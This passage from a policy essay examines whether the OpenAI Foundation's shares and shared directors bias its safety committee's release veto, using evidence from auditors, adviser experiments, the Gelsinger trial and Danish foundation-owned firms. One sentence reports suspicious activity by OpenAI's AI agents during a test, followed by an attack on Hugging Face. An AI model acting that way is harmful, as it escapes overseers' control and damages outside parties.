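| Robin Vince | No | Yes | Heads BNY, an OpenAI customer |
| Sue Desmond-Hellmann | No | Yes | None |

These ties are separate from the endowment. If the Foundation sold all its shares, Vince's bank would still be a customer and Ogunlesi's firm would still invest in data centers. The Foundation would also still have nearly all its money in OpenAI even if all six directors gave up their outside interests.

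The ties don't always favor a release. A bank that uses OpenAI's models wants them to be secure and might welcome a delay that prevented a leak of its data. There can also be good reasons to appoint people with such ties. *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms* (Dina, 2026) connects the arrival of Vélez and Vince with the planned stock market listing, for which their financial experience is useful.

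On the committee, only D'Angelo has a listed tie. Wiblin recalls that D'Angelo voted to remove Altman in November 2023, so a commercial relationship with OpenAI doesn't seem to have made him afraid of its chief executive. The full board looks less independent. Six of its eleven directors sit outside the committee. All six help direct OpenAI Group, and five have a listed tie. If a simple majority can narrow the committee's authority, these six could do it without any votes from committee members.

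Sharing directors can also be useful, and Whitmer notes that related companies often do it. A director who sits on both boards can bring the Foundation's view directly into OpenAI Group's meetings, with less friction than if the boards were separate. But the director has to remember which organization he is serving at any moment, and Whitmer expects even able people to find this hard. Whitmer would have preferred roughly the reverse of the present arrangement, with about two shared directors and the rest separate.

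### Where the committee gets its information

The committee's members have other jobs, and they have to judge systems that thousands of hours of testing may not fully explain.

*Not For Private Gain* found no public evidence that the Foundation employs anyone to help oversee OpenAI Group. The Foundation's announced hires work on grants and general operations, and it hadn't appointed a chief executive by September 2026. It may have other staff it hasn't announced.

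Testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's restructuring, suggests that Taylor, the Foundation's chair, sees safety as the company's job, even though the Foundation is supposed to check the company's safety decisions. In May 2026, a lawyer asked him whether the nonprofit had staff dedicated to AI safety research. Taylor indicated that it didn't and called it a "grantmaking organization". He said that the public benefit corporation was the part of OpenAI that "does AI research and ensures safety". Not For Private Gain objects that this leaves out the Foundation's duty to oversee the company. Taylor's answer doesn't prove that he had forgotten the veto, because the question was about research, and a committee can oversee research without conducting any.

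OpenAI Group has to lend the Foundation people and other resources at no charge, under an agreement that neither has published. Whitmer thinks the committee could use this agreement to call on the company's employees and to get access to models and computing power. This would help with the workload, but it would introduce a personal interest that the committee's members don't have. Many employees own OpenAI shares, so someone who prepared the committee's papers could gain from the release under review. That person would also return afterwards to managers who may have wanted the release. They could influence the decision without falsifying a result, by choosing which tests to describe first and which doubts to call minor.

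Even honest employees can only report what they have noticed. On 27 June 2026, OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity by its AI agents to a test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The attack on Hugging Face followed in July. Not For Private Gain says outsiders don't know whether the committee had heard about the earlier failures. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation of the attack.

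The endowment has little to do with this weakness and could help fix it. Wiblin argues that the Foundation could pay a team of 100 without selling much more of its stake. Even at $1 million a person, such a team would cost about 0.05 percent of the endowment a year. The Foundation can therefore afford its own experts, and if it has none, it has chosen not to hire them. Christiano brings technical knowledge to the committee, but he is one part-time member.

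### What the critics object to

Most critics of the arrangement object to the shared directors, the business ties or the lack of staff. Alnoor Ebrahim's doubts about shared directors and Robert Weissman's view that the nonprofit's control is illusory do not depend on the Foundation owning shares.

Not For Private Gain even counts the endowment as a benefit of the restructuring, because it lets the nonprofit start spending sooner. The group wants a second director who serves only the Foundation, a chief executive for the Foundation, and staff for the committee. Whitmer signed the group's report, so his support for these demands isn't independent confirmation. In the interview with Wiblin, he worried about pressure on the committee from the company and from investors such as Microsoft. He also wished the nonprofit received part of OpenAI Group's revenue, which would give it cash without selling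 shares. The conflict would remain, because delaying a product would also reduce revenue, probably sooner than it reduced the share price.

Philanthropy watchdogs come closer to addressing the endowment. Orson Aguilar, a leader of the coalition Eyes on OpenAI, finds it hard to see how essentially the same board can pursue a charitable mission and maximize profits. Catherine Bracy of the nonprofit TechEquity calls the Foundation "a glorified corporate social responsibility program". Both complaints concern control and purpose. The coalition also wants the Foundation to diversify its assets, but the reason it gives is that the AI bubble might burst, not that the shares could influence the committee.

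Judith Bell of the San Francisco Foundation is concerned that shared leadership, governance and "financial dependence" bind OpenAI's nonprofit to the company, according to the Chronicle of Philanthropy. The quoted words are the reporter's, and Bell doesn't apply the concern to a decision about a model. She prefers the settlements of the 1990s, when California let nonprofit health insurers become businesses only after they had placed their charitable assets in separately governed foundations. OpenAI could end the dependence by doing the same, but a fully separate foundation would have no veto over releases unless the state created one by other means.

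### The case for the present structure

Wiblin, who is critical of OpenAI, made the best case he could for the restructuring. He argued that investors might refuse to put hundreds of billions of dollars into a company that a nonprofit fully controlled, and OpenAI would then fall behind developers with weaker safeguards. If the Foundation gives up some control but keeps the power to stop a release, it can still restrain a company that is able to compete. Whitmer thought this reasonable if OpenAI really is more careful than its competitors, but he pointed out that it had raised plenty of money under the old structure. He added that OpenAI's mission is to make AGI benefit everyone, which doesn't require OpenAI to build it first.

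One of the podcast's listeners argued that the new structure might work better than the old one. The nonprofit formally had complete control before, but OpenAI had behaved like an ordinary technology company for years. The directors may actually use a narrower power that they recently agreed to and that two attorneys general are watching. Whitmer called this view reasonable, although he would rather have held OpenAI to its original promises.

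The ordinary shares also give the Foundation some protection against other investors. According to Wiblin and Whitmer, shareholders can remove a director of OpenAI Group with a two-thirds vote, and Whitmer understands that they can remove at most a third of the board in a year. If the Foundation holds 22.3 percent and votes to keep the director, removal requires the votes of about 86 percent of the remaining shares. If the Foundation had sold its shares, the new owners might vote for removal, which would still require two-thirds of all the shares. Investors can't remove anyone from the Foundation's board this way, but three members of the committee probably sit on both boards. The Foundation's stake may tempt it to approve a release, but it also makes it harder for investors to remove these members from OpenAI Group's board for blocking one.

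The committee's members are also part of the defense against financial influence. When Christiano joined, he wrote that he was encouraged by how seriously the other members, the rest of the board and OpenAI's leadership took the risks. He knows the subject well and has little reason to understate the danger, since he thinks losing control of AI could kill most people. But he gave this assessment of his colleagues before he had made any decisions with them, and he added that joining did not mean he endorsed OpenAI's safety practices. He wants outsiders to judge the company by behavior and results they can verify.

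## Evidence from other overseers with money at stake

Christiano's colleagues may take the risks as seriously as he says and still underestimate them. Many people who check products for danger depend on someone who wants the product approved, and researchers have measured how this affects their judgment. None of these researchers studied a charity that can veto releases by a company it partly owns. The closest comparisons are auditors, hired advisers, chief executives and a university that tested a treatment while owning shares in the company behind it.

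### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence that financial dependence changes safety reports comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution have had to submit an environmental audit every year. Each plant chooses and pays its auditor, and can hire a different one the next year. Many auditors apparently didn't do all the work, since plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while taking and analysing the required samples at a typical textile plant cost about 40,000.

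Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement. The study covered all 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat that had to hire a private auditor. The researchers randomly chose about half of these plants to follow new rules for two years. They assigned auditors to this group at random and paid the auditors from a central fund, at a flat fee averaging 45,000 rupees per audit. Independent engineers repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings without warning, and in the second year auditors whose readings were closer to the engineers' earned more. The remaining plants continued to choose and pay their own auditors.

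Under the old rules, auditors reported 29 percent of readings as within the legal limit when the engineers found them above it. The readings for soot and dust from boilers show that auditors did this by reporting figures just under the limit, which could please a client without attracting attention. The table gives the share of these readings between 75 and 100 percent of the limit.

| Who chose and paid the auditor | Auditors' readings just under the limit | Engineers' readings just under the limit |
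|---|---|---|
| The plant | 73% | 19% |
| The researchers | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, the new rules reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some false reports remained, as the gap between 39 and 14 percent in the second row shows.

In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked both at plants that chose and paid their auditors and at plants under the new rules, which did neither. These same firms reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules, so the whole difference can't be due to the rules attracting more honest auditors.

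Plants under the new rules also became somewhat cleaner. About six months after the last audits, their pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Most of the reduction came from cleaner waste water, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, presumably because the regulator punishes extreme readings most severely. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could also be chance. A few very dirty plants under the old rules account for part of the 0.21 gap, which fell to 0.11 when Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 percent of readings.

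The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, repeat readings and pay for accuracy together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and some parts would probably not work alone. One clue that pay for accuracy mattered is that reported pollution at the plants under the new rules jumped by 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when that pay began. But there was no comparison group under the same rules without that pay, so another change at the same time may have caused the jump.

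Selling its OpenAI shares would cut the Foundation's financial tie to the company, as central payment did in Gujarat, but nobody would be repeating the company's safety tests. The Gujarat experiment doesn't show that cutting the tie is enough.

The auditors also differ from the committee's members because they earned their living from the plants and could lose a client by telling the truth. OpenAI's employees, who test its models and often own its shares, resemble the auditors more closely. Outsiders could repeat a random sample of the employees' tests, much as the engineers did, but they couldn't check the committee's final judgment in the same way, because no instrument measures the chance of a disaster that hasn't happened.

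### Advisers who gained nothing

Laboratory experiments suggest that bias doesn't require personal gain, so the committee's members could be biased even though they don't get richer when they approve a release. Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010), in *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, divided 112 paid participants into groups of four. In each group, a buyer and a seller, each with an adviser, negotiated the price of a company. All four read the same information.

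After advising their clients, the 56 advisers each gave the experimenter a private estimate of the company's value. They were told to be as impartial as they could, and they earned an extra $3 if they came within $3 million of $14 million, the value set by a panel of accounting and finance professors. The sellers' advisers still valued the company at $17.6 million on average, and the buyers' advisers at $9.8 million.

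Some advisers received a fixed $9, some earned more if their client got a better price, and some might receive a further payment from the client afterwards. These differences in pay had no significant effect on the private estimates. Even advisers on the fixed fee, who gained nothing from a high or low price, leaned toward their client's side.

They also had little idea how biased they were. The buyers' advisers thought their role had lowered their estimates by about $130,000, but the estimates averaged $4.2 million below the professors' figure. *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence* (Moore, Tetlock and colleagues, 2006) calls the gradual version of this "moral seduction" and uses it to explain why professionals often don't notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

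The bias appeared again in an experiment with another 112 people, in which every adviser received a fixed fee. The sellers' advisers estimated $16.5 million and the buyers' advisers $11.3 million. Spending a few minutes getting to know their clients, rather than never meeting them, made no significant difference. When offered a bet on their own accuracy, 57 percent bet that they were within $1.5 million of the professors' figure, but only 25 percent of all the advisers were that close.

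Students and other volunteers might be easier to sway than professionals. The same paper tests this to some extent in an experiment with 139 auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms, nine of whom later withdrew their answers. Each auditor read five difficult accounting cases. Those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounts 29 percent of the time, compared with 21 percent for those who imagined working for an outside investor. The two groups' estimates of the correct figures didn't differ significantly. The imagined employer affected approvals even though the auditors had reasons to be on their guard. They had recently come from Arthur Andersen, which shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice, and the consent form they signed had "Auditor independence and bias" in its title.

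These results weaken the defense that the committee's members have nothing to gain. They also raise doubts about the mission-only rule, which tells members to ignore stockholders' financial interests. The advisers were given a similar instruction and offered money to follow it, but they couldn't. However, the reward was only $3, and a director who fears a catastrophe has a far stronger reason to be accurate than someone who spends an afternoon pricing a company.

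The experiments are more relevant to the complaint about shared directors than to the complaint about the endowment. Each adviser first argued for one side and then had to judge impartially. The three committee members who probably also help direct OpenAI Group are in a similar position, and selling the Foundation's shares would not change their double role. Someone whose main task at OpenAI is to look for dangers may develop the opposite bias, toward caution, and may find it just as hard to notice.

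The experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect of the amount of pay, because its 56 advisers were split among six combinations of role and pay, with about nine people in each. The sums were also only a few dollars, so the results can't show how $190 billion affects a board.

### Stock options and recalls

Research on chief executives involves larger sums and also covers products that can hurt people. Boards often pay chief executives in stock options, which are rights to buy shares later at a set price, to encourage them to take more risks. Gilroy (2015) explains in *Throwing caution to the wind* that people usually assume executives avoid risks because they could lose their income, job and reputation after a failure.

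*Throwing Caution to the Wind* (Wowak, Mannor and Wowak, 2015) found that companies whose chief executives received a larger share of their pay in options were more likely to recall a product later, and recalled products more often. According to Public Citizen, the companies came from two industries that the US Food and Drug Administration regulates closely, and each had at least $10 million in sales and assets. Romanek (2015), in *Consumer Safety*, quotes Adam Wowak explaining that the researchers averaged the share of pay in options over two years and looked at recalls in the following year.

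According to a press report quoted in Strategic CSR's *Stock options* (2016), raising options from 25 to 75 percent of a chief executive's pay increased the probability of a recall by 35 percent. This is probably a relative increase, which would raise a 10 percent chance of a recall to 13.5 percent.

This is a correlation, so it is much weaker evidence than the experiment in Gujarat. A board that wants to rush new products to market may both grant more options and accept more defects, and measuring the options before the recalls doesn't rule that out. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of danger. A company has to notice a defect and act on it, so a careless company that hides defects could have fewer recalls than a careful one.

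Even if options do cause recalls, the finding applies only to the Foundation's warrant, which made up about 16 percent of the value of its holding at the end of 2025. Morgenson (2015), in *Safety Suffers as Stock Options Propel Executive Pay Packages*, describes options as a "heads-I-win, tails-I-barely-lose arrangement", because an executive gains from a rise in the share price but doesn't lose in the same way from a fall. The warrant works like this, but the Foundation's ordinary shares lose value along with the company.

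Wowak and colleagues also found a weaker link between options and recalls when the chief executive had founded the company or had led it for longer. Founders may care more about the company's survival or reputation than about the next rise in its share price. This gives some support to the argument that a mission-locked owner would resist a hasty release, because it too has a lasting attachment to the company's purpose. But long-serving executives could just as well be more experienced, or already own so much stock that new options hardly affect them.

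### The university that owned part of Genovo

In an institutional conflict of interest, the organisation itself has money at stake, rather than an individual auditor, adviser or executive. Medical schools faced this problem long before OpenAI existed. They test drugs and treatments on patients, and some own shares in the companies that hope to sell those treatments. A task force of the Association of American Medical Colleges still called institutional conflicts a "new phenomenon" in its report, *Protecting subjects, preserving trust, promoting progress II* (2003).

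Researchers who later surveyed American medical schools defined the term more broadly, counting a conflict whenever an institution's financial interests "affect or reasonably appear to affect institutional processes", according to Medical News Today's *Conflict Of Interest Policies In U.S. Medical Schools Show Disparity*. By this definition, the Foundation has an institutional conflict whether or not its wealth has ever influenced the committee's judgment.

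The best-known case is the death of Jesse Gelsinger in a trial at the University of Pennsylvania. *The Gelsinger Case* (Steinbrook, 2008) traces the financial ties to 1992, when the geneticist James Wilson helped found Genovo, a company with the right to market his discoveries. The next year, the university recruited Wilson to direct its Institute for Human Gene Therapy. By 1999, Genovo was giving the institute more than $4 million a year, about a fifth of its funding according to The Daily Pennsylvanian (2000). Wilson and his family owned 30 percent of Genovo, and the university owned 3.2 percent.

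The university knew about the conflict from the start. In 1995 its conflict-of-interest committee asked how Wilson could make unbiased decisions about research in which he had a financial interest. Members also worried that his roles could affect how the medical school allocated its resources. A draft of the minutes included a question, omitted from the final version, about how Wilson and the university could avoid liability "if a patient died" from a product studied there.

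The committee let Wilson keep his shares but recommended that they carry no votes and that he stay off Genovo's scientific advisory board. These measures limited his influence over the company, but his financial interest could still sway him because his shares would gain just as much from a successful trial. The measures Steinbrook describes also did not affect the university's own 3.2 percent stake.

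The trial, which began in 1997, tested a treatment for an inherited liver disorder that lets ammonia build up in the blood and can damage the brain. The researchers used a disabled cold virus, an adenovirus, to carry a working gene into the liver. They were looking for a safe dose, so they didn't expect the participants to benefit. Gelsinger was 18. His disorder had put him in a coma in December 1998, but doctors considered it generally under control with diet and drugs. He was the eighteenth participant and the second to receive the highest dose. He died on 17 September 1999, four days after the infusion.

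#### What killed him and what people alleged

An autopsy and later studies showed that Gelsinger died of organ failure after his immune system reacted violently to the virus. The virus had spread beyond his liver into his spleen, lymph nodes and bone marrow.

Investigators also found serious lapses in how the researchers ran the trial. On the day of the infusion, Gelsinger's liver wasn't working well enough to meet the trial's entry requirement. Earlier participants had shown liver damage severe enough that the protocol required the researchers to stop the trial, and the researchers hadn't immediately told the FDA. They had also been slow to report that monkeys had died after much larger doses, and the consent form didn't mention those deaths. Wilson contested many of the FDA's accusations.

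The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Gene Therapy at Penn Should Go Forward* defended the researchers by arguing that none of the lapses appeared connected with the death. The lapses may not have caused the immune reaction itself. But Gelsinger would not have received the infusion that day if the researchers had applied the entry requirement, and he might never have received it if they had stopped the trial after the earlier liver damage.

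Nobody has shown that money caused the lapses, though Gelsinger's father, Paul, alleges it. In *A comment from Paul Gelsinger on gene therapy and informed consent*, he writes that the university's conflict-of-interest committee basically ignored the financial conflicts, and that this blinded everyone involved to the dangers. He adds that the researchers "were not bad men". His account of blindness resembles what Moore and colleagues observed in their advisers, but he overstates the committee's neglect. It reviewed the case in detail and then chose mild remedies. Wilson said the prospect of money had not influenced any clinical decision. The university said he had no part in recruiting or treating patients, although he had worked on the trial's design and the analysis of its results.

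Overseers with no reported stake in Genovo approved the trial too. A federal advisory committee on gene research voted for it 12 to 1, with four abstentions, after some members had questioned its safety, and the FDA also let it proceed. So financial interest isn't needed to explain the original decision to run the trial. These approvals do less to excuse the later failures to report bad results, which kept information from the outside reviewers.

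The courts never ruled on the matter. The family sued in September 2000 and settled privately within two months. In 2005 the university agreed to pay the federal government $517,496 over alleged false statements, and Children's National Medical Center in Washington, whose researcher had helped lead the trial, agreed to pay $514,622. The parties did not admit the government's allegations, according to the terms quoted in The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case*. The government's case was about false statements and patients' consent, so the settlement doesn't show whether the shares had influenced anyone.

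#### What universities changed

In April 2000, an outside panel appointed by the university's president advised that, in clinical trials, it could be unwise for a researcher or the university to hold shares, even if the shares had "no practical effect whatsoever". The panel recommended this as a precaution and didn't claim that the university's 3.2 percent had caused harm. It thought investments in computer technology were different because they involve "no responsibility for patient care". By the same reasoning, the Foundation should be treated like a hospital, because although its investment is in computer technology, its committee has to protect people from what that technology may do.

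Four months later, Targeted Genetics agreed to buy Genovo. Wilson was to receive shares then worth about $13.5 million, and the university shares worth about $1.4 million. The shares later fell sharply, so both may have received much less. The Daily Pennsylvanian reported a prepared statement in which Wilson said he had played no part in the decision to merge.

In 2003 the university adopted a rule that barred researchers from running a trial while they had a significant financial interest in its sponsor, except in compelling circumstances. For a publicly traded company, a significant interest meant more than $10,000 in shares or more than 5 percent of the company. Before granting an exception, the university would consider the size of the interest, how much the research could affect its value, the danger to participants and whether safeguards could manage the conflict. The rule covered researchers,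 not the university's own investments. If it were applied to the Foundation, a stake of over 20 percent would far exceed the limit, and the first three considerations would count against an exception. The argument for an exception would have to rest on safeguards such as the mission-only rule and the attorneys general.

The university also strengthened the offices that checked its research. The office that staffs its review boards grew from 5 to 23 full-time employees between 1998 and 2005. Not For Private Gain calls for this kind of change at the Foundation, which could make it without selling any shares.

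Other universities moved slowly. The survey of medical schools found that at least two-thirds had rules about their officials' financial interests, but fewer had rules about the institution's own. In 2008 the Association of American Medical Colleges and the Association of American Universities tried to speed up adoption with joint recommendations, *Protecting Patients, Preserving Integrity, Advancing Health*, which a committee had worked on for more than two years. Inside Higher Ed reported that they went further in prescribing what institutions should do and, in some cases, what they shouldn't. The recommendations came more than eight years after Gelsinger's death and were not legally binding.

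### When the gain is charitable

The auditors in Gujarat and the chief executives stood to gain personally, and the laboratory advisers worked for clients who did. The money at stake for the committee's members would go to medical research and other grants, and none of the experiments tested that kind of gain. It could be a weaker temptation, because a member who blocks a release doesn't lose a client or a bonus.

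A charitable gain could also be harder to resist. Moore and colleagues suggest why pay made so little difference to their advisers. People who take a side for money can attribute their choice to the money without changing what they believe, whereas people who take it for some other reason may come to believe in it. If so, a committee member who hoped to fund research on Alzheimer's disease might be less alert to the influence than an executive with stock options. But Moore and colleagues offered this explanation after seeing their results and didn't test it.

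The University of Pennsylvania is the closest match, because it is also a nonprofit and could have spent its gains on research and teaching. But the case can't isolate the effect of an institution's shares, because Wilson's personal stake was more than nine times as large as the university's, and Genovo was also paying for part of his institute. The university's $1.4 million was also trivial for an institution of its size, whereas the Foundation has almost all its wealth in one company. Nobody has established that the university's stake influenced its decisions, but if it did, the Foundation's could have a larger effect.

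No figure from these studies can be used as *w*, the weight on the endowment in the decision rule. The 80 percent fall in false reports in Gujarat measures how often auditors misreported a number, not how large a risk they would have accepted. A shift in the committee's threshold from 1 to 1.3 percent, as in the rule's first example, would be too small to detect in an experiment like the one with 56 advisers, whose two groups differed by nearly $8 million in valuing a company worth $14 million.

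The opposite argument is also almost untested in this research. The auditors' clients wanted a clean report, the executives with options gained more from success than they lost from failure, and Genovo's owners needed a successful trial. None of these studies isolates an owner that has nearly everything in one company, can't pay its profits out to anyone and may hold its shares for decades. Foundations that own companies in Denmark and Germany fit that description much more closely.

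## Evidence from companies owned by foundations

Foundations control about a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the drugmaker Novo Nordisk, the brewer Carlsberg and the shipping company Maersk. Bosch and Bertelsmann in Germany have similar owners. Much like the OpenAI Foundation, these foundations typically control a single company and can't pay its profits out to private individuals. If such owners are more patient than ordinary shareholders, the OpenAI Foundation's stake might make it more willing to accept the cost of delaying a release.

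### Why a foundation can afford to wait

*The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) describes how a foundation usually comes to own a company. Near the end of his career, the founder irrevocably gives a controlling block of shares to a foundation. The foundation's first directors choose their successors, who later choose theirs. Directors of the Danish foundations earned a little over $13,000 a year on average, with no bonus or stock options. Their average age was 64, so few of them were probably trying to impress a future employer.

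Foundation ownership removes several sources of pressure. The foundation has no shareholders who expect dividends, so it can leave profits in the company. There are no heirs who might want cash and no fund that has to repay its investors by a certain date. A hostile bidder can't buy control, because the foundation holds most of the votes and can refuse to sell. The Carlsberg Foundation, for example, has controlled its brewery since 1882.

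*Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) explains impatience in terms of discounting. An owner who discounts the future at a yearly rate r values a dollar due in t years at 1/(1 + r)^t dollars today. The paper cites estimates that American managers use discount rates about twice their companies' cost of capital.

Suppose capital costs a company 7 percent a year, and delaying a product would cost it $1 billion now but prevent an expected loss of $2 billion ten years later. At 7 percent, avoiding that loss is worth $1.02 billion today, slightly more than the delay costs. A manager who discounts at 14 percent values it at only $0.54 billion and releases the product. A patient owner can therefore favor a delay even if it cares about nobody outside the company.

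Hansmann has also argued that when customers can't judge what they are buying, they have more reason to trust a nonprofit, because its managers can't keep the gains from cheating them. Hansmann and Thomsen don't think this explains why foundations own breweries and shipping lines, since customers can judge beer and shipping well enough. The argument fits AI better, because few customers can test a model for serious dangers. But the protection is strongest when nobody who runs the business can profit from it, and many of OpenAI Group's employees own shares.

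The Danish foundations also have a different purpose from the OpenAI Foundation. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint company, is typical in requiring the foundation first to secure the company's continuation and development, and only then to give to charity from the profits. A director following such a charter has a strong reason to protect the company from disaster, but not to sacrifice it for public safety. The OpenAI Foundation's mission is to benefit humanity and doesn't depend on OpenAI surviving, so its directors could justify a veto that would be hard to defend under Hempel's charter. Because of this difference, the long lives of Danish companies are weak evidence of whether a foundation would issue such a veto.

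### Danish companies compared

Thomsen and colleagues compared 394 foundation-owned companies with about 50,000 other Danish companies from 2003 to 2012. The foundation-owned companies averaged 817 employees and the others 38, so the researchers adjusted for size, profitability and industry. They also compared the foundation-owned companies separately with family firms, defined broadly as companies in which a family held at least 5 percent.

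The table's first two columns of figures are plain averages, and the last two give the difference after the adjustments. The long-termism index runs from 0 to 1 and combines nine measures of investment, employment and financing.

| Measure | Foundation-owned | Other companies | Adjusted difference from all others | Adjusted difference from family firms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed or absorbed by another company | 1.5% | 2.8% | Odds about a third lower | No clear difference |
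| Equity as a share of assets | 52% | 42% | 11 points higher | 6 points higher |
| Executives leaving per year | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.07 fewer | 0.03 fewer, weak evidence |
| Long-termism index | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.01 higher | 0.01 higher |

The clearest difference is that foundation-owned companies borrowed less, so they had more of their own money to absorb a bad year. The difference in the long-termism index was tiny and came mostly from the financing part, with less from the investment part. Foundation-owned companies scored no higher than others on the employment part and, among large companies, scored lower on the investment part.

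Foundation-owned companies lost more executives per year because they had more of them. After the researchers adjusted for this, executives at profitable foundation-owned companies were less likely to leave than those at other companies. After a year of losses, that difference disappeared, and foundation-owned companies lost more executives than family firms did. The data don't distinguish dismissals from resignations, but Thomsen and colleagues think the foundations were reacting quickly to poor results.

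The largest difference was in survival. The researchers estimated that 30 percent of foundation-owned companies survive past the age of 40, compared with 10 percent of other companies. Part of this gap is misleading, because a founder may wait about 30 years before giving the company to a foundation, so companies that fail earlier count only against the other group. But the gap persists among companies still operating at 30. About 80 percent of the ordinary ones no longer existed by 60, compared with 30 percent of the foundation-owned ones.

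### Profits and selection

These companies don't seem to have given up much profit by being patient. Hansmann and Thomsen summarize earlier studies in which Danish foundation-owned companies earned about as much on their shareholders' money as other companies did, with steadier earnings. Researchers in Germany and Sweden found similar results. This is surprising because economists usually expect managers to grow lazy when nobody can dismiss the board above them.

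However, the comparison probably overstates how well foundation-owned companies perform. Foreign companies often buy the most profitable Danish companies, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the comparison group. Foundations usually refuse such offers, so their best companies stay in the data. Foundation-owned companies also find it harder to raise capital, so they may invest only in their most profitable projects. That would raise their average return even if they were passing up other worthwhile investments.

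Founders may also be more likely to set up a foundation when the company is already strong. Hansmann and Thomsen doubt that this explains the results, because the companies in their sample had been foundation-owned for about four decades on average, and an early advantage should have faded by then. That reply is reasonable for profits but works less well for debt and patience, because a cautious founder could make his habits last by writing them into the charter and choosing directors who shared them. Thomsen and colleagues accept that long-term thinking may lead to foundation ownership as well as result from it.

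Neither study included banks, and the record of Denmark's foundation-owned banks is much worse. A 1988 law let cooperative savings associations become companies controlled by foundations. Of the 17 that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and a later investigation partly blamed the foundations' directors for poor supervision. These foundations had no private owners demanding a quick profit, yet they still failed to restrain the banks' managers.

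Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that the banks lacked an admired founder whose work the directors felt bound to continue, though they couldn't test this idea. If they are right, it is hard to say whether the OpenAI Foundation resembles the banks in this respect. The nonprofit came before the business, so it didn't receive a successful company from a retiring founder. One of its founders, Sam Altman, still runs the business and sits on the Foundation's board. The directors have a mission to identify with, but the banks' history suggests that foundation ownership offers little protection when the directors don't supervise.

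Some of the money for this research came from foundations that own companies. In *Corrigendum* (2019), Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed that nine such foundations, including the Novo Nordisk Foundation, had helped fund the project behind their comparison. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* (2020) records a further grant to Steen Thomsen of about 1.05 million Danish kroner. The researchers did report several results unfavorable to foundations. But Thomsen co-wrote both Danish studies, so neither independently confirms the other.

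### Distance between the boards

Foundations vary widely in how separate they are from the companies they own. In 39 percent of the Danish cases that Hansmann and Thomsen studied, every member of the foundation's board also sat on the company's board. A few foundations shared no directors with the company.

The researchers used these differences to look for the effects of distance between a foundation and its company. They followed 110 companies between 2003 and 2008 and gave each foundation up to five points for distance. A foundation earned one point each for sharing no more than two directors with the company, having an office elsewhere, owning other companies, sharing ownership of the company with outside shareholders, and having a general charitable purpose.

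Companies that shared no more than two directors with their foundation earned 6.4 percent a year on their assets, while the others earned 3.8 percent. After adjustments for size, age, industry and year, each additional point was associated with a return about 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given that the average return was 5 percent.

Profitable companies might be more able to afford separate boards and offices. To check, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 scores for 84 of the foundations. A high score in 1998 predicted higher profits in 2003 to 2008, but high profits in 1998 didn't predict a high score later. This supports their view that distance came before higher profits, although profits in a single year are a noisy measure. The evidence is weaker for separate boards alone than for the whole score. The link with profits also disappeared when the researchers compared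 each company only with itself over time, but few foundations had changed their structure enough for this test to be informative.

Distance could help because directors who sit on both boards have to judge their own decisions. A separate board can look at the company as an owner would. It may also be more willing to dismiss a chief executive. Each additional point on the score was associated with 1.6 times higher odds that the chief executive would change from one year to the next. This association was stronger when profits were low, though the evidence for that was weaker.

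Some overlap was better than complete separation, however. Returns were highest when up to a quarter of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board. On a typical board of six, that meant one or two people who could tell the others what was happening inside the company. At OpenAI, the overlap is probably nine directors out of eleven, or 82 percent. Tyler Whitmer prefers about two shared directors, which is close to the overlap that had the highest returns in Denmark.

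Denmark originally required directors of a foundation-owned bank to make up more than half of the foundation's board. The Danish parliament abolished this requirement in 2011, after the bank failures and after learning of Hansmann and Thomsen's early results. Other foundations that own companies must now explain why if most of their directors also sit on the company's board.

For OpenAI, this supports the critics who want fewer shared directors, but Hansmann and Thomsen measured profit, not safety. A director who doesn't help run the company may more easily notice any kind of failure, including a careless safety test, but may also notice sooner that a competitor is growing faster. If the OpenAI Foundation separated the boards but its directors still judged the company mainly by its value, they might press harder for releases. Separation would be more useful if the independent directors had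 their own safety staff and regularly received test results.

The point for a charitable purpose is also relevant to the bias argument. Hansmann and Thomsen expected a foundation with charitable work to fund to care more about profits, because its directors would see them as a way to fund that work. "In effect, such foundations have a profit motive," they write. They also cite an experiment by Oege Dijk and Martin Holmén in which people worked more diligently for someone who gave the income to charity than for someone who kept it. But their own data offer little support for this expectation. Companies whose foundations had a general charitable purpose were slightly more profitable, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after they controlled for the other features. Some foundations without the point supported a particular cause, such as medical research, and may have cared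 just as much about profits.

### The Hershey trust tries to sell

The United States has few comparable companies, because a 1969 tax law stops private foundations from holding more than 20 percent of the votes in a business. One exception is the chocolate maker Hershey. The Milton Hershey School Trust, a charity, controls the company and uses its income to run a boarding school for children from poor families.

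*Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (Klick and Sitkoff, 2008) gives an example of how this dependence affected the company. Milton Hershey's immediate successor worried that a swing in cocoa prices would hurt the school. When demand for chocolate soared after the Second World War, he rationed the company's products instead of building new factories, and had silos built to store an enormous reserve of cocoa beans. Klick and Sitkoff partly blame these decisions for Hershey's weak position abroad.

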